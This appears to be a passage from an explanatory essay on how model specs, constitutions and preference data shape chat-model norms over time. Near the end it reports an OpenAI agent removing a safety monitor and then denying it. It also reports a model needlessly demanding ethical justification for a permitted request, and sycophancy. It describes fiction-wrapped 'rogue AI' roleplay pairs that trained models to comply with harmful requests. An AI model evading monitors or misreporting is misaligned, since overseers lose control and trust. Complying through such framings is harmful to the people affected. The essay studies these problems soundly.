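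OpenAI announced the February 2025 change in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). The change was meant to let people explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* notes that restrictions against concrete harm stayed in place. The later dates, up to August 2026, come from OpenAI's release notes. The list may be incomplete because OpenAI does not write a blog post about every revision. Some press reports, including Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026), give 21 January as the constitution's date.

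On average, OpenAI announced a revision of the Spec about every five months and a change to ChatGPT's everyday manner about every seven weeks. It updated the tone or style of its everyday chat models four times between February and May 2026, with no Spec revision between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI may have been training the models to follow rules already in the Spec, or it may have been responding to user feedback. The Spec's revision dates would not show either kind of change.

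A revision can also look larger than it is. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganized the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), found the new version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, with some real changes. OpenAI added a section telling the model to support human oversight and correction, and moved the rule about controlling the side effects of the model's actions from a level that users cannot override to one that they can. It also removed the sections "love humanity" and "be curious", which Mowshowitz thinks is a mistake, because he doesn't consider loving humanity a matter of style.

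Some revisions reflect changes in the models' abilities more than changes in people's opinions. In August 2026, OpenAI removed guidance written for models that predate its reasoning models. The earlier guidance included, for example, advice to show the working before the answer to a difficult calculation. OpenAI reports that newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning.

### Which texts the companies use in training

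Anthropic states that it uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude also uses it to produce example conversations, answers that follow the constitution, and rankings of possible answers. All of these can help train later versions of Claude, and the rankings serve the same purpose as preference data. Anthropic writes the document mainly for Claude and treats it as the final authority, so all other training should be consistent with it.

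OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people, as it explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It trains its models toward the behavior in the Spec and tests them against it, but leaves the training methods out. In 2025, consistency with the Spec was one of the reward signals for GPT-4o. OpenAI's announcements don't show which dated version of the Spec was used for the signal in a particular model.

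Neither document contains all of its company's norms. Anthropic gives Claude further guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity, and the constitution does not fully fit some of its specialized models. OpenAI keeps some internal policy distinctions out of the Spec. Project Lily's instructions for reviewers, which the public knows about only through the press, are another written source of norms. Either company could change such a text without leaving a public record of when it did so.

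### Collective alignment

In 2025, OpenAI compared the Spec with the opinions of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that roughly a third of them lived in the United States and that all had to be able to read English. They ranked four answers to each prompt, and the prompts covered subjects where people disagree about the right behavior. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different views, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. The participants also explained their choices and wrote their own criteria.

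Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, so together they produced roughly 5,000 to 20,000 rankings, or 30,000 to 120,000 pairwise comparisons. That would be enough to train a reward model, but OpenAI used the rankings to look for weak points in its written principles.

To do this, it had GPT-5 Thinking read the Spec and rank the same answers. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time, and especially often on honesty, expressing uncertainty and fairness. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

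OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into edits to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether a ranker using the edited Spec would agree with people more often. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against the participants' explanations. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed.

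Internal reviewers accepted some proposals, put off others and rejected the rest. They worried, among other things, that looser rules might make mass manipulation easier, a risk that someone ranking answers to a single prompt would have no reason to consider. The revision of 12 September 2025 came 16 days after OpenAI published the results. OpenAI's release notes mention clearer wording about when the model should keep a developer's instructions confidential, along with "several other improvements based on public input" that they don't itemize. They list the revision's new way of handling refusals separately, without mentioning the public.

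The participants never saw the final proposals, so OpenAI does not know whether they would have approved. It also acknowledges that the method does not capture how people's principles shift over time. But it published the responses, so someone could put the same prompts and answers to a similar group a few years later to see whether opinions had changed. Few of the datasets behind chat models would allow such a clear comparison.

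### Whether a new text makes old labels harmless

The strongest evidence that written principles can change the norms is how quickly developers can revise them. OpenAI revised its Spec little more than two weeks after publishing its survey results, while a small contract for human comparisons takes about six weeks to deliver. A text can also cover a problem before anyone has gathered many comparisons about it. When OpenAI added the section on emotional reliance in October 2025, it did not have to wait for raters to see enough conversations with lonely users. Once a rule is in the text, the developer can apply it to every new answer, so even a large dataset can reflect a norm written a week earlier.

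It is harder to tell when a given model learned the rule. Publication can come after training, as it did with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. A user, Richard Weiss, got the model to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt, and Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the company had used the document in training (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Anthropic published the official text about two months later. Weiss could not get Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to reproduce the document. This suggests that Anthropic introduced it between the two models, although failing to extract a text is weak evidence that a model was not trained on it.

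A company can also publish its principles before training models on them. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it usually aims the Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' current behavior, and that training may lag behind revisions. If the October 2026 text follows that pattern, models should catch up with it by the end of January 2027. OpenAI gave free users a new version of GPT-6 on the day it published that text, but the shared date doesn't prove that this version was trained on it. The training data for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, ended on 6 August, 12 days before the Spec's previous revision. Unless OpenAI was already using a draft of that revision, as Anthropic had done with its own principles, it trained Astra on an older version.

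When training produces behavior that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI may correct the model or change the Spec. If it changes the Spec, the new text describes behavior that the model had already learned, possibly from old preference data.

In the simpler version of Constitutional AI, the judge was a language model without post-training, so what it had learned about polite and friendly people came from the web and books, plus a few worked examples in its instructions. For the version with written reasoning, Anthropic used a model already trained with RLHF on human judgments of helpfulness. No person labeled the new pairs for harm, but preferences from those earlier judgments could still affect the verdicts.

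OpenAI describes the same problem in its survey, where the ranker's earlier training on human preferences likely influenced how it read the Spec. OpenAI's example is a rule that the model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which different readers could apply quite differently. Some of the 80 percent agreement may come from that earlier training rather than from the text. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much. Developers who use an outside judge, as Ai2 did with GPT-4o for Tülu 3, are even less able to find out where its preferences came from.

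Models have also begun to influence the documents. Anthropic asked earlier versions of Claude for comments on the constitution, and OpenAI had a reasoning model propose edits to the Spec. People made the final decisions at OpenAI, but an earlier model's norm could still enter the text as a suggestion, and a related model could then apply it.

The newest documents probably increase the judge's influence. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes a move away from training Claude to follow a simple list. Anthropic believes that a model which understands the reasons behind a rule will cope better with unforeseen situations. That is plausible, but it leaves more to what the model has already learned. Under OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, the model should follow relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around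 Five Core Values* (2026). A general instruction can't list all of those norms, so the model has to learn them from its training data. The same revision removed most of the style rules. Unless OpenAI keeps those rules internally, ChatGPT's tone and formatting now depend more on examples and preference judgments, and the age of those judgments matters more.

Finally, models do not always follow their written principles. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Spec, the model should write the plan without first demanding an ethical justification. A model can fail at this because training never covered a similar case, or because it learned the right answers for the wrong reasons and so behaves differently in other situations. OpenAI considers deliberative alignment helpful but not a complete solution. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites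 its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October text. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anthropic also warns readers of its constitution to keep in mind the gap between intention and reality.

In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests that covers as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a few examples each. It found that its newer models comply better than its older ones, and it believes most of the improvement is real. A small part comes from grading the older models by more recent rules. A 2024 model that followed the first Spec perfectly could still lose points where OpenAI has since changed the rules.

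## 2025 and 2026: does older preference data mean older norms?

A chat model trained on judgments from 2022 has outdated norms only if some of those judgments concern contested questions, people have since changed their minds about them, and training carries the older view into the model. There is good evidence on what training does, some on what the data contain, and very little on how fast people's judgments of chatbot answers change.

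### How much of the data concerns contested questions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who traced sycophancy through three sets of human preferences, also counted what the conversations were about. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept the 41,787 in which the user made at least one claim. One conversation can fall under several subjects:

| Dataset | Examples kept | Facts | The user's own actions or work | Moral or interpersonal | The user's view of themselves |
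|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,064 | 91.7% | 47.9% | 12.6% | 13.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 86.4% | 63.9% | 18.1% | 9.8% |
| Community Alignment | 10,964 | 59.4% | 69.4% | 30.2% | 37.0% |

Moral or interpersonal claims therefore appear in about 7,900 of the conversations, or 19 percent. HH-RLHF, which dates from 2022, has the smallest share. A developer who replaced it with Community Alignment would get newer judgments but also more than twice the proportion of moral questions, so a change in the model's norms could come from either difference.

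These percentages exclude conversations in which the user makes no claim, though some of those are also contested. For example, a bare request for a lock-picking guide still forces a model to choose between norms.

The labels favor flattery only weakly. In 8.8 percent of HH-RLHF pairs, only the preferred answer agreed with the user inappropriately, and in 6.4 percent only the rejected answer did. For Chatbot Arena the figures were 10.9 and 8.8 percent, and for Community Alignment they were almost equal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these labels, so nobody knows how much of this small difference a model would pick up.

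### Changed minds or inconsistent answers

Few studies ask the same people the same moral question more than once. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did so in *Moral Change or Noise?*, where participants chose which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, including dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes.

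The analysis covers 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks. About a thousand others dropped out early or failed attention checks. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people would not recognize them.

On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers least when nearly everything favored one patient, and most when each patient had several advantages.

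The instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained small models on the answers, including one that adapts DPO to this task. That model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent reasoning were both unstable than for people whose answers and apparent reasoning were both stable. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together.

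The researchers also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. In three cases out of four, errors for the unstable group increased with the number of comparisons since training. This is consistent with drifting preferences, but two weeks is very little time for anyone's values to change.

People may change their answers because their values have changed, or because they were tired, distracted or never sure. Some participants gradually relied on fewer features. Their later answers are the better guide if they had worked out what mattered to them, but the earlier ones are better if they had grown weary of weighing eight features at once. The recorded choices look the same either way, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

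Repeating a comparison within one session helps a little to separate noise from changed values. Someone who gives two different answers on the same afternoon has probably not changed their values, so the rate of these reversals is a rough estimate of the noise. Reversals between sessions may reflect changed values only if they are more frequent than that.

Son and colleagues give newer judgments more weight. Like any method that favors recent data, this helps if people have learned something and hurts if they have merely become careless. They simulated the drift in judgments, so their results do not show that real drift is large enough to need correcting.

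People also revise their judgments once they find out how an answer turned out. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people used a browser extension for two weeks. It asked them to rate a chatbot conversation immediately, then again when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. In 71 follow-ups, trust fell more often than it rose, and participants attributed the changes to checking the answer rather than to time passing.

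The study is tiny and its statistical evidence is weak, but it points to a flaw that a newer dataset would share. Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so they may not know its consequences.

### What three years of drift would look like

Keswani and colleagues expect that preferences may change more over longer periods, but they leave this to future work. An assumed example shows how hard such a change would be to see. Suppose that a share p₁ of raters preferred the more cautious of two answers in 2023, and that a share p₂ prefers it in 2026. Two randomly chosen raters from the same year disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A rater from 2023 and one from 2026 disagree with probability

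p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁).

The disagreement rate between raters from different years equals the average of the two same-year rates plus (p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of raters who prefer the cautious answer in each year. If that share falls from 70 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2026, raters from the same year disagree 42 percent of the time in 2023 and 48 percent in 2026, an average of 45 percent. Raters from different years disagree 46 percent of the time. The ten-point change in opinion therefore adds one percentage point of disagreement, and a twenty-point change would add four.

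Ordinary disagreement between raters is far larger than a ten-point drift in preferences. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their crowdworkers on about 37 percent of a small sample of pairs. A developer who had one new person re-judge each of a few hundred old pairs would have almost no chance of noticing a ten-point drift. To detect it, the developer would need many judgments of each pair from when the data was first collected and many new ones.

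A reward model averages over many raters, so the same drift matters more in training. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a share p of raters prefers one answer to another, the gap between their scores is log(p/(1 − p)). The gap is 0.85 at 70 percent and 0.41 at 60 percent, so the ten-point drop roughly halves the reward for caution. If support falls from 55 to 45 percent, the other answer gets the higher score.

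Old labels are therefore most likely to mislead on questions where the public is almost evenly divided. Raters also disagree most on response pairs about these questions, and Nvidia's filter for HelpSteer3 would have dropped some of those pairs. The ten points are only an assumption. Opinions about how a chatbot should behave could move faster because the technology is new, or they could hardly move at all.

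### What preference training did to Olmo's values

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) measured how Olmo 3 7B Instruct's values changed from one training stage to the next. According to *Where do LLM values come from*, a longer account of the work, the test consists of 43,960 requests, each involving an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as "goal orientation" or "trauma responsiveness". An AI judge rated how far each answer favored either value, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the ratings into one score per value.

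Safety-related values rose during SFT, which included examples written for safety, and fell during DPO. The final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, changed little.

Sun and colleagues then tried to predict the effect of DPO from the preference data without training on it. A network computes internal numbers, called activations, as it reads a text. The researchers recorded them for the chosen and the rejected answer in each pair and took the difference. They also used example answers to find a direction uᵥ in the activations for each value v. The predicted change in v was the average over all pairs of

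(a_chosen − a_rejected) · uᵥ,

where a stands for the activations. Ranking the values by this number gave an order close to that of the real changes, with a Spearman correlation of 0.741. (A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order, and 0 no relationship.) Using just 1 percent of a dataset gave similar predictions, which suggests that many pairs each contribute a little to the change in values.

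The result is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the change came from Olmo refusing fewer requests after DPO. In this test, a refusal counts in favor of many safety-related values at once, so the method may only have detected that the data discouraged refusing. But when to refuse is itself a contested norm, so the experiment does show preference data changing at least one norm.

Goodfire examined the same data in more detail in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a model read the pairs, used a tool to separate its activations into recognizable concepts, and tested which concepts were more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, this comparison predicted which behaviors DPO would strengthen or weaken with an R² of 0.9, accounting for about 90 percent of the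 variation.

The main finding, which Ai2 also described later, was that training on these pairs made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Many of the pairs responsible wrap the request in fiction. In one, the user invents a lawless world and asks the model to play a rogue AI that finds a drug dealer; the chosen answer plays along and the rejected one refuses. The models also gave more links on sensitive subjects, nearly all to invented addresses. Sycophancy stayed about the same overall but rose in response to profound-sounding nonsense about physics, an increase that an ordinary test would miss.

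Goodfire sells tools for inspecting data, so it has an interest in finding such problems. But the pairs are public, and an earlier experiment supports the causal claim. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* reports that OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. Retraining without the pairs the method flagged cut this behavior by 63 percent, and retraining with the chosen and rejected answers swapped in those pairs cut it by 78 percent.

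The age of its preference data does not explain Olmo 3's weaker safeguards. Ai2 assembled the data in 2025, mostly from answers by recent models. A model trained on recent preference data can learn a norm that no one held, so Olmo 3 became more compliant without anyone needing to change their opinion of drug dealers.

### When the better answer is no longer good enough

The same project provides the most direct evidence that old preference data can make a newer model worse. In *Where do LLM values come from*, the researchers trained Olmo, after SFT, with DPO on the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. Olmo became less safe, even though the chosen answers in this data are generally safer than the rejected ones. (The Hugging Face user xiaoqingsun004, who trained Olmo on the helpfulness comparisons, appears to be one of the researchers.)

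The researchers say this happened because even the chosen answers were much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. When a crowdworker in 2022 picked the less harmful of two bad answers, training on that choice years later pushed Olmo toward answers less safe than its own.

This can happen even if people today agree with every one of those crowdworkers about which answer was less harmful. The problem is closer to the staleness that *StalePO* describes in translation than to a change in norms. It also limits the encouraging results from delta learning, because here the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, yet the model became less safe. This is one experiment on one 7B model, but it gives developers a reason to check old safety pairs against their current model's answers before reusing them.

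### Pretraining and example answers

Chat models' norms may also come from pretraining rather than from preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models tended to rank words about achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models tended to rank words about relationships higher. In an earlier comparison of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences, the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored "Love" highest.

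Christian and colleagues found the same difference in Llama and Gemma before any post-training. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. Two developers using the same new preference data could therefore end up with reward models that value different things.

SFT matters at least as much. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points during training and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. SFT on WildChat made a small Llama 3 model 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral about immigration, while SFT on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, made it 15 points more likely to be supportive. The models acquired these stances early in SFT, from data not designed to teach any opinion on immigration.

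Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed the stances much less. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took a similar position and differed in length, tone or style. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which is slightly too strong, since support on climate questions rose by 27 points with one variant of DPO.

They also built pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answer was chosen. When the opposing answer was chosen, the model moved only partway toward opposition, because SFT had already made it lean toward support. Preference data can change a model's stance considerably, but the two old datasets that developers reuse most often rarely contain pairs with such opposing answers.

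The evidence also suggests that sycophancy comes from earlier stages of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models, Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, on three benchmarks. After SFT, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

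Three of those four increases were in Olmo 3, at 2 to 4 points each. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) treats Olmo's increase during DPO as significant and looks for the cause in the data. An AI judge labeled fewer than 1 percent of the answers sycophantic, and more of those were rejected than chosen. Removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced the behavior only slightly. The suspected cause is delta learning, in which a model can learn a difference between two answers even when neither answer shows it openly.

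This evidence weakens the link between old preference data and old norms, but a model's norms can also be old because its pretraining text or example answers are. Bhatia and colleagues think models learn neutrality from WildChat because many of its replies come from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A developer could replace every preference pair and still pass on the caution of 2023 through SFT. But preference training can change what a model learned earlier, as when DPO reversed part of what Olmo had learned about refusing during SFT.

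Some behavior that looks like a norm depends on the conversation itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. In a separate experiment, they trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose rubrics stressed either a value such as supportiveness or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the two versions differed by only 3 points. The experiments used different models, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a chatbot's memory of its user may affect its flattery more than the date of its training data does.

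### Who the raters were

Arena visitors and Community Alignment's annotators may have differed over flattery because of the year, but the raters and their tasks differed too. Language does not seem to explain the difference. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues restricted Community Alignment to English, the overall preference for agreeable answers stayed close to zero, at 0.7 points.

The formula for drift also applies to two groups asked in the same year. If support for an answer differs by 20 points between two countries and by 10 points between 2023 and 2026, the difference between countries adds four times as much disagreement. These figures are again assumed, but they suggest that a developer with money for one collection round may learn more by asking kinds of people it has never asked than by asking the same kind again. About 20 workers produced most of Anthropic's early data in 2022.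 Data from 20 similar workers in 2026 would be newer but would reflect much the same outlook.

This is a reason to consider more than the age of the labels, but it doesn't make old data representative. A dataset from 2022 records only its raters' views that year, so it can't include the views of people who began using chatbots later.

### Pairs about code and quality

Most preference pairs have little to do with morals. Ettinger and colleagues list four sources in Olmo 3's data that consist of programming tasks, science questions and instructions with precise constraints. These supply 91,954 prompts, or 35 percent of the total, and mathematics adds more. People probably judge a correct sorting program the same way they did in 2023, so the average age of all the labels overstates the risk of outdated norms.

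A preference pair can influence answers on subjects it never mentions. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) examines which brands and everyday things models prefer. It searched 260,000 of Olmo's DPO pairs for requests for product advice and found only three in which the chosen answer named the model's eventual favorite brand first. DPO still changed the model's preferences. When asked to choose a sauce, Olmo 3 7B picked pesto 5 percent of the time before post-training, 27 percent after SFT and 67 percent after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72 percent to 6 percent.

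Olmo expresses a liking for pesto that nobody at Ai2 set out to teach it. If preference training can produce this with almost no explicit examples, the share of pairs about moral questions is a poor guide to how much the data affects a model's norms. If a developer renews only the pairs on sensitive subjects, older preferences in the other pairs may still influence the model.
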